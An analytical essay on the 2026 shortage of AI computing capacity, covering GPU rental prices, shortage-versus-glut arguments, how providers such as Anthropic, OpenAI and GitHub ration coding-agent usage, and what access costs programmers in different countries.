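With 25,000-token prompts, the 27,000 GB200 and 21,000 GB300 racks could generate an average of 125,000 tokens per second per rack, or 10.8 billion a day. An average rack could therefore serve 10,800 people at a million tokens a day each. If a rack needs 130 kilowatts, that is about 12 watts per person.

The 130-kilowatt figure seems about right for the servers alone. At Colossus 2, servers draw 1,910 watts per GB200 chip, or about 138 kilowatts for a rack of 72. Other IT equipment, cooling and electrical losses raise the total to about 220 kilowatts. GB300 racks probably need somewhat more.

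| Prompt length | Output tokens per person per day | People per rack | Watts per person, at 130 kW a rack | Watts per person, whole facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1 million | 10,800 | 12 | 20 |
| 25,000 | 25 million | 432 | 300 | 510 |
| 128,000 | 1 million | 900 | 144 | 240 |
| 128,000 | 25 million | 36 | 3,600 | 6,100 |

For 30 million people, the servers would need between 0.4 and 108 gigawatts, and whole facilities between 0.6 and 183, depending on how heavily people use the models. The world's AI data centers could draw about 46 gigawatts, by the rough estimate in the section on electricity. The heaviest use would take about four times that, and the next heaviest would take about 15 gigawatts, or a third of it.

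Reusing 95% of each prompt would reduce the heaviest case from 183 gigawatts to about 70, still far more capacity than exists. More efficient chips would reduce it further, while larger models and spare capacity for busy hours would increase it.

Electricity isn't a large part of the cost for any of these users. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 240 watts running all day costs less than a dollar, and 6,100 watts costs about $22. A programmer using 25 million output tokens a day would pay about $300 for them at Kimi K2.6's prices.

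### What chip rents show

Companies that lack chips can rent them by the hour or on longer contracts. A shortage of capacity should raise rental prices, and they did rise through most of 2026, though not steadily.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) compared finding chips early in the year to booking a seat on the last flight out. In April, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reported that renting a Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour, 48% more than 60 days earlier. Longer contracts became more expensive too. In May, cloud providers told Baseten, a company that runs AI models for others, that its B200 rate would rise from $2.63 to $5.10 an hour when it renewed in October, according to Longport's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double*.

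Rents for older chips sometimes fell. BeInCrypto's *Nvidia’s Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper* reported that H200 rents dropped from $7 to about $4 an hour in three weeks in May. They had recovered most of that loss by November, so a sharp fall in this market doesn't necessarily mean a glut is beginning.

*SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in late November SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about that much, so the cut mainly removed a premium that smaller customers had paid. Anthropic also chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below the market rate of $6.53.

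Fifty thousand chips amount to only about 4% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it has now. The company also took over spare capacity from SpaceX's AI unit, according to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic may just be replacing older chips with better ones.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* later described a sudden excess of servers. Brokers told the same outlet that some startups were quietly renting out capacity they had committed to but didn't need (The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Faisal notes that one of these startups earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, so it isn't renting out servers because it is failing. Chips often sit idle between training runs while startups still owe rent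 on them.

Faisal also reports that prices for some long leases fell 30% to 40% within a few weeks, and server makers cut prices and shortened delivery times. These changes are more worrying for chip owners than one startup's spare servers, but the evidence comes from market participants' accounts of certain leases.

Price indexes were mixed. The next table compares prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) with falls in the data company Ornn's index of actual rental deals, as reported by Parekh. Ornn's index peaked in mid-October for the B300 and in early November for the other two GPUs.

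| Chip | Price per hour, 28 November | Change in a week | Ornn's index, change from recent peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% | Not given |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% | −16% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% | −9% |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% | −24% |

The columns are more consistent than they look. A price can rise for a week and still be below its peak, and both sources show the B300 falling. Some of the remaining difference arises because the indexes measure different prices. In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median of $3.53 among advertised H100 rates, 29% above the $2.74 for completed rentals. Sellers can give discounts without lowering their advertised prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces with surveys of contract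 prices. An index with more long contracts will reflect a fall in lease prices that hourly rentals may not show.

The H200 rented for more than twice as much as the H100, which is just as fast at arithmetic but has less memory. Differences in contracts may explain part of the price gap, but the gap fits the other evidence that memory has become the scarcer resource.

Rents were also still far above the cost of providing the chips. The first cluster at Colossus 2 cost about $83,000 per GB200 processor, including the building. Spread over five years, that is about $1.90 an hour, plus 30 cents for electricity. At $9.52 an hour, a B200 rented continuously would bring in $83,000 in a year. Owners also have to pay for staff, financing and idle time, but in a glut, competition would push rents much closer to cost. Many owners could still make a profit if rents halved.

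Rents don't measure programmers' demand alone, because research labs, image generators and everyone else bid for the same chips. But high rents do make serving programmers more expensive, especially in long coding sessions. At $9.52 per chip per hour, a rack of 72 chips rents for about $685 an hour. By Epoch AI's estimates, a fully used rack could write a million tokens for about $1.50 of rent with 25,000-token prompts, or $18 with 128,000-token prompts. Reusing 95% of the longer prompts would cut the $18 to about $7.

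### Shortage, mismatch or glut

In May, Epoch AI thought a shortage of computing capacity was near or had already begun, particularly for agents with long prompts. It expected the price of tokens from large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, expected access to hardware to become a competitive advantage for startups and cited a Bank of America projection that demand would exceed supply through 2029.

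Suppliers' forecasts and orders give this view some support. TSMC expected chips to be scarcer in 2027 than in 2026, and memory makers have reportedly sold all their 2027 output. But the companies that placed those orders expected demand to keep growing, and companies sometimes order more than they need when they fear a shortage.

Token prices haven't followed Epoch AI's prediction so far. Parekh shows that B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. He treats this as evidence for the Jevons paradox. He may be right, but three months of data can't distinguish that effect from other causes, such as better models attracting new users or research using more chips.

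Jing Sima, a strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, expects overbuilding. She said in July that capacity catches up with or overtakes demand in every investment cycle (高, 2026, *AI周期走到“加时赛”*). She said that about 20% of customers accounted for 80% of token use. The top 1% of users spent over $7,000 a month on AI, while the median user spent about $11. Companies were also moving to cheaper models, and downloads of coding agents had stopped growing.

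Concentrated use could lead to either spare capacity or a shortage. A few large customers could free a great deal of capacity by cutting their budgets, but it would soon fill if even a small share of light users started working like the heaviest ones. The flat downloads are weaker evidence, because a programmer downloads an agent once and can then use more of it every month. Surveys and OpenAI's own data show that use of coding agents kept growing.

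Sima suggested watching rents for older chips, because small companies cut their spending first and large ones stop renting old chips while they wait for new ones. In late November, the rent for the H100, the oldest chip in the table, was rising, while the rent for the B300, the newest, had fallen furthest from its peak. That doesn't match the pattern she described, though the rent for the H200 had also fallen from its peak.

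She also argued that the hardware would lose value faster than its owners could earn it back. By her figures, the large cloud companies will own about $2.5 trillion of AI assets by 2030. If these assets lose 20% of their value each year, the annual loss is $500 billion, more than the companies' combined profits of about $400 billion in 2025. Such losses could ruin investors without leaving any chips idle, and programmers would benefit if owners had to rent out their hardware cheaply.

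Capacity would exceed demand for computing only if that demand slowed a great deal. Sima expects AI investment to be about the same in 2028 as in 2027. With flat spending, the world's stock of AI compute would still grow roughly 1.6-fold a year at first, because chips keep improving, and demand would have to grow more slowly than that. This could happen if budgets run out or cheaper models take over most coding, but it would be a sharp change from 2026.

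A temporary mismatch explains the reports of late 2026 better than a general glut does. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, so Parekh expects some of those chips to become available in the United States. SpaceX has to find new tenants quickly because either side can end its contracts with 90 days' notice. JPMorgan estimated in June that chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and the newer chips will be more powerful.

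That also helps explain why long leases got cheaper while a B200 still cost more than $9 an hour. A company that needs chips this week has to pay today's price, while one signing a three-year lease has to consider what the same chip will be worth in 2028, after better ones have arrived. Falling lease prices are therefore a sign that people expect the chip shortage to ease. They could be wrong, since the memory shortage may delay some of the new supply.

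One company can have more chips than it needs while another is short, so spare servers don't automatically help programmers who are short of capacity. Someone using Claude benefits only if Anthropic, or a cloud company that runs its models, rents those servers and can run Claude on them. A few weeks between two training runs may be long enough for that, because a company can send coding requests to the extra servers and later redirect those requests elsewhere.

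## How scarce capacity is shared among programmers

When a provider gets more requests than its chips can handle, it has to delay some, refuse some or give weaker answers. It could raise prices until enough customers left, but Heim told Scientific American that AI companies preferred usage limits, which leave everyone with some access. Flat monthly fees make some limit almost unavoidable, because a subscriber who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same fee.

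### Ways to ration

| Method | How it saves capacity | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Session limit | Caps use over a few hours, often five | People who work in intense bursts |
| Weekly limit | Caps total use over seven days | People who run agents for hours or in parallel |
| Peak-hour limit | Makes allowances run out faster at busy times | People whose working day falls in the peak |
| Higher price | Drives some buyers away | People with little money |
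| Charging by use | Puts a price on every extra request | Heavy users who had a flat rate |
| Weaker default | Uses a smaller model or less reasoning | People who don't notice or can't change it |
| Paused sign-ups or staged release | Keeps new users out for a while | Newcomers |
| Dropped product | Frees all the chips it used | Everyone who relied on it |

GitHub sets session limits on Copilot to prevent overload at busy times and weekly limits to control the cost of long, parallel jobs. For both, it weights the tokens used by a multiplier for each model. If the allowance were 10 million weighted tokens, a programmer could use 10 million tokens from a model with a multiplier of 1, but only 2 million from a model with a multiplier of 5.

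Many providers also let users pay to continue after they reach a limit. For each request, OpenAI's software draws on the user's allowance first, then checks for paid credits if necessary. Codex users can also buy an instant reset, according to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*. Users who reach a limit therefore have to wait unless they can afford to pay extra.

### March to June 2026

Anthropic first rewarded users for avoiding busy hours by doubling five-hour allowances outside a six-hour weekday peak from 13 to 28 March, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Before the promotion ended, it also made allowances run out faster during the peak, but left weekly limits unchanged. An Anthropic engineer quoted in MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026) said this was meant to manage growing demand. He expected about 7% of users to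 hit session limits they wouldn't have hit before.

The peak ran from 5 to 11 a.m. US Pacific time. That covered most of the working day in New York and the afternoon in western Europe, but only a couple of working hours in San Francisco. In India it began at 5:30 p.m., so programmers there could do most of a normal day's work without the penalty.

Other changes that spring are harder to attribute to a shortage. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Anthropic also stopped outside tools such as OpenClaw from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Axios reported that it later allowed them again, but with a separate monthly credit. Both changes would save computation, but that alone doesn't show why the company made them.

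OpenAI was closing Sora, its video generator, as Codex reached four million developers a week. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* and The Decoder both say OpenAI did so partly to free computing capacity. That explanation comes from press reports, but it fits OpenAI's other decisions at the time. The company also introduced daily limits on its Plus plan to prevent very long sessions, and a $100 plan for people who wanted more.

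In April, GitHub paused new sign-ups for Copilot's Student, Pro and Pro+ plans, tightened usage limits and removed Anthropic's Opus models from Pro. GitHub said that long agent sessions were using far more computing than the plans allowed for, and that a handful of requests often cost more than the monthly fee. Existing customers kept access to Copilot. Sign-ups reopened gradually from 17 June, with an option to pay for use beyond the plan's allowance, according to GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026).

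On 6 May, Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. Anthropic said the deal would add more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 MW within a month. The same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits, ended the peak-hour reduction and raised limits for customers who pay by the token. Elon Musk said the site was available because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2 (from Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*).

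If Anthropic divided its chips in the same proportions as its spending, it served customers with roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Colossus 1 has about 300,000, so using all of it for customers would have raised serving capacity by around 60%. An increase of that size could plausibly support the new limits, because most people never reach their limit and doubling it doesn't double use.

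Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, raised the possibility that the shortage also explained some of Anthropic's less popular decisions, such as weakening Claude Code, removing it from some $20 subscriptions and banning corporate accounts. The shortage itself is well established. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an event on 6 May that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen "something more like 80x". According to Tech Brew, he thought it better to lose customers for a while than to go bankrupt after overestimating demand.

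### July to December 2026

Claude Code's weekly limits rose by 50% on 13 May, in a promotion that Anthropic repeatedly extended (*Anthropic's Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). With the August extension, Anthropic said it hoped to make the increase permanent but warned that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks (Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*). Jeroen Vonk, the blogger who reported this warning, does his heaviest work just after his weekly limit resets.

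Anthropic kept half of its 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limits. Saini (2026) reported in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans* that from 14 September the limits would be permanently 25% above the old standard. Le Monde Informatique's *Claude Code : ses limites hebdomadaires actuelles réduites de 17 %* described the same change as a 17% cut. Both figures are right, since the first is measured from the old standard and the second from the increased limits.

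OpenAI lifted Codex's five-hour limit for Plus, Pro and Business users on 12 July, according to a reply in *Has the 5-hour usage session been removed from Codex CLI?* (2026), a thread on its community forum. It restored the limit for Plus subscribers on 25 August (9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*). A plausible reason is a shortage of chips, because a five-hour limit spreads demand over the day more than a weekly limit does.

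In September, OpenAI paused new sign-ups for its $200 Pro plan because demand for GPT-6 Astra was straining its systems, and said it was adding capacity (Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). In May, the $100 version of Pro normally offered 5 times the Plus limits and the $200 version 20 times, according to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, so the $200 version gave twice as much use per dollar. That may be why OpenAI paused it first.

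On 30 October, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified $200 subscribers but kept their weekly limits (EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026)). These subscribers can now use a week's allowance in one continuous session.

In late November, OpenAI told Codex users by email that it had been undercounting some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Gupta (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the email gave no figures. Barlow (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* that users could reach their limits up to 40% faster. At the full 40%, a seven-day allowance would last five days. OpenAI attributed the correction to a metering mistake, and nothing in its announcement ties it to a shortage.

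From December, ChatGPT and Codex share one allowance on OpenAI's Plus, Pro and Business plans. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* explains that the allowance is measured in tokens, that stronger models use it up faster and that quick "Instant" chats don't count. OpenAI expects that most people won't have to wait for resets more often than before. But a programmer who also uses ChatGPT for long research tasks will have less left for code.

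By December, Claude Code's standard limits were clearly looser than in March. But a programmer who runs agents all week gained only 25%, while the world's capacity for agents was growing several-fold a year. Much of the new capacity probably went to new customers, stronger models and research. The percentages can't be converted into a number of tokens per programmer, because that depends on the model and the length of the conversation.

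Anthropic has also limited access to its models over concerns about misuse. In April, it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was unusually good at hacking. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. More data centers wouldn't lift either restriction, and ordinary programmers couldn't pay to get around them.

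### What access costs a programmer

Claude's paid plans for individuals cost $20, $100 and $200 a month in late November, according to Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*. The $100 plan has five times the weekly allowance of the $20 plan, and the $200 plan has ten times. All three cost the same per unit of allowance, but people on the $20 plan have to buy credits to use Fable, the strongest model on offer. The $100 plan includes Fable for up to half of the weekly limit and gives subscribers priority when traffic is high.

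The next table compares these prices with three levels of monthly pay. The pay levels are illustrative round numbers for a rich, a middle-income and a poor country, not national averages. The last two columns assume a million output tokens on each of 20 working days, at the prices derived from Epoch AI's mix of input and output.

| Monthly pay | $20 plan | $200 plan | Pay per use, Claude Opus 4.7 ($1,200) | Pay per use, Kimi K2.6 ($240) |
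|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 2.4% |
| $2,000 | 1% | 10% | 60% | 12% |
| $400 | 5% | 50% | 300% | 60% |

If a programmer's output is worth what they earn, a $200 plan is worthwhile to an employer only if it makes the $10,000 programmer at least 2% more productive, or the $400 programmer at least 50% more productive. A flat rate often gives heavy users more computing than they pay for, so replacing subscriptions with charges for each token would raise their costs, and this would hurt most where pay is low.

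Most programmers spend far less than the heaviest users. Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts the average cost of Claude Code in companies at about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, with 90% of users staying below $30 a day. At Opus 4.7's prices, $13 buys about 220,000 output tokens, which suggests that a typical programmer uses fewer tokens than an intensive user, who uses 300,000 to 1 million a day. Developers who mostly use cheaper models would get more tokens for the same money.

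### Company budgets

According to Axios, some companies, including ServiceNow and Uber, used up their AI token budgets for all of 2026 in the first part of the year. This can happen without anyone being careless. If a company budgets for steady use but its use doubles every quarter, the money runs out in late July.

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicted in June that AI coding costs would overtake the average developer's salary by 2028. It assumed that token use would keep rising, that light users would become regular ones, that vendors would move from charging per person to charging by use, and that infrastructure costs would push up model prices. The announcement gave no dollar figures.

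Anthropic's average for Claude Code spending comes to between $1,800 and $3,000 per developer a year. To match a salary of $120,000 in two years, that spending would have to grow 40- to 67-fold, or about six- to eightfold a year. Matching a salary of $24,000 in the same time would take growth of about three- to fourfold a year. A programmer paid $2,400 a year may already cost less than the tokens an average Claude Code user consumes.

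I think the forecast is unlikely to come true for well-paid developers. Token use could grow that fast, but the assumption that prices will rise doesn't fit 2026, when Anthropic's token prices roughly halved in three months. Companies would also cut back long before the bill matched a good salary. Gartner itself recommends setting spending thresholds, sending simple tasks to small models and training developers to leave unnecessary text out of prompts. Developers whose employers follow this advice would face their employer's limits as well as the provider's.

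### Open-weight models and local hardware

A programmer who runs out of Claude or Codex usage can switch to an open-weight model. Kimi K2.6 scores eight points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, which is about six months of progress at the recent pace. The best model leads by 12 points on Artificial Analysis' newer index, which suggests the gap may be wider in practice.

For routine fixes, a model as capable as the best ones of six months ago is often good enough, and Kimi costs about a fifth as much as Opus, according to Epoch AI's price figures. In a November report, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the companies using Chinese open-weight models. Gartner (2025) expected open models to take 30% of companies' spending on generative AI by 2028. If open models still cost a fifth as much as closed ones then, that spending would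 buy about two-thirds of the tokens.

Running such a model privately is harder. Kimi K2.6's parameters take up 500 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card can hold. Two B300 chips have 576 gigabytes, which leaves room for the caches of about 16 long coding sessions. Renting the pair for 176 working hours a month would cost about $3,800 at late November's prices. Split among 16 programmers, that is roughly $240 each, which is near the top of the average range for Claude Code, even though Kimi K2.6 is a weaker model.

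Renting chips only moves the shortage elsewhere, because rented chips come from the same limited supply. A model small enough to run on a programmer's own computer adds capacity and has no weekly limit. In 2025, the best of these models were up to a year behind the frontier. Heim expects the memory shortage to make ordinary devices more expensive, which would probably include computers good enough to run a model.

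### Limits by region

Where a programmer works can restrict access too. Astra came out without an EU data zone, which keeps processing within the European Union (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*). A European bank or hospital that must keep its data in the region couldn't use Astra, even if OpenAI had chips to spare in the United States.

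Anthropic plans to run more of its models in Asia and Europe through Amazon, partly because customers in finance, healthcare and government need this. It intends to add capacity in democratic countries with suitable laws and secure supply chains, so programmers elsewhere may continue to depend on distant data centers. Anthropic charges 10% more for requests billed at its data residency rate.

Open-weight models avoid the problem because a company can run them in any data center it trusts. But American contractors may lose that option, because the House committee chairs consider Chinese models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work.
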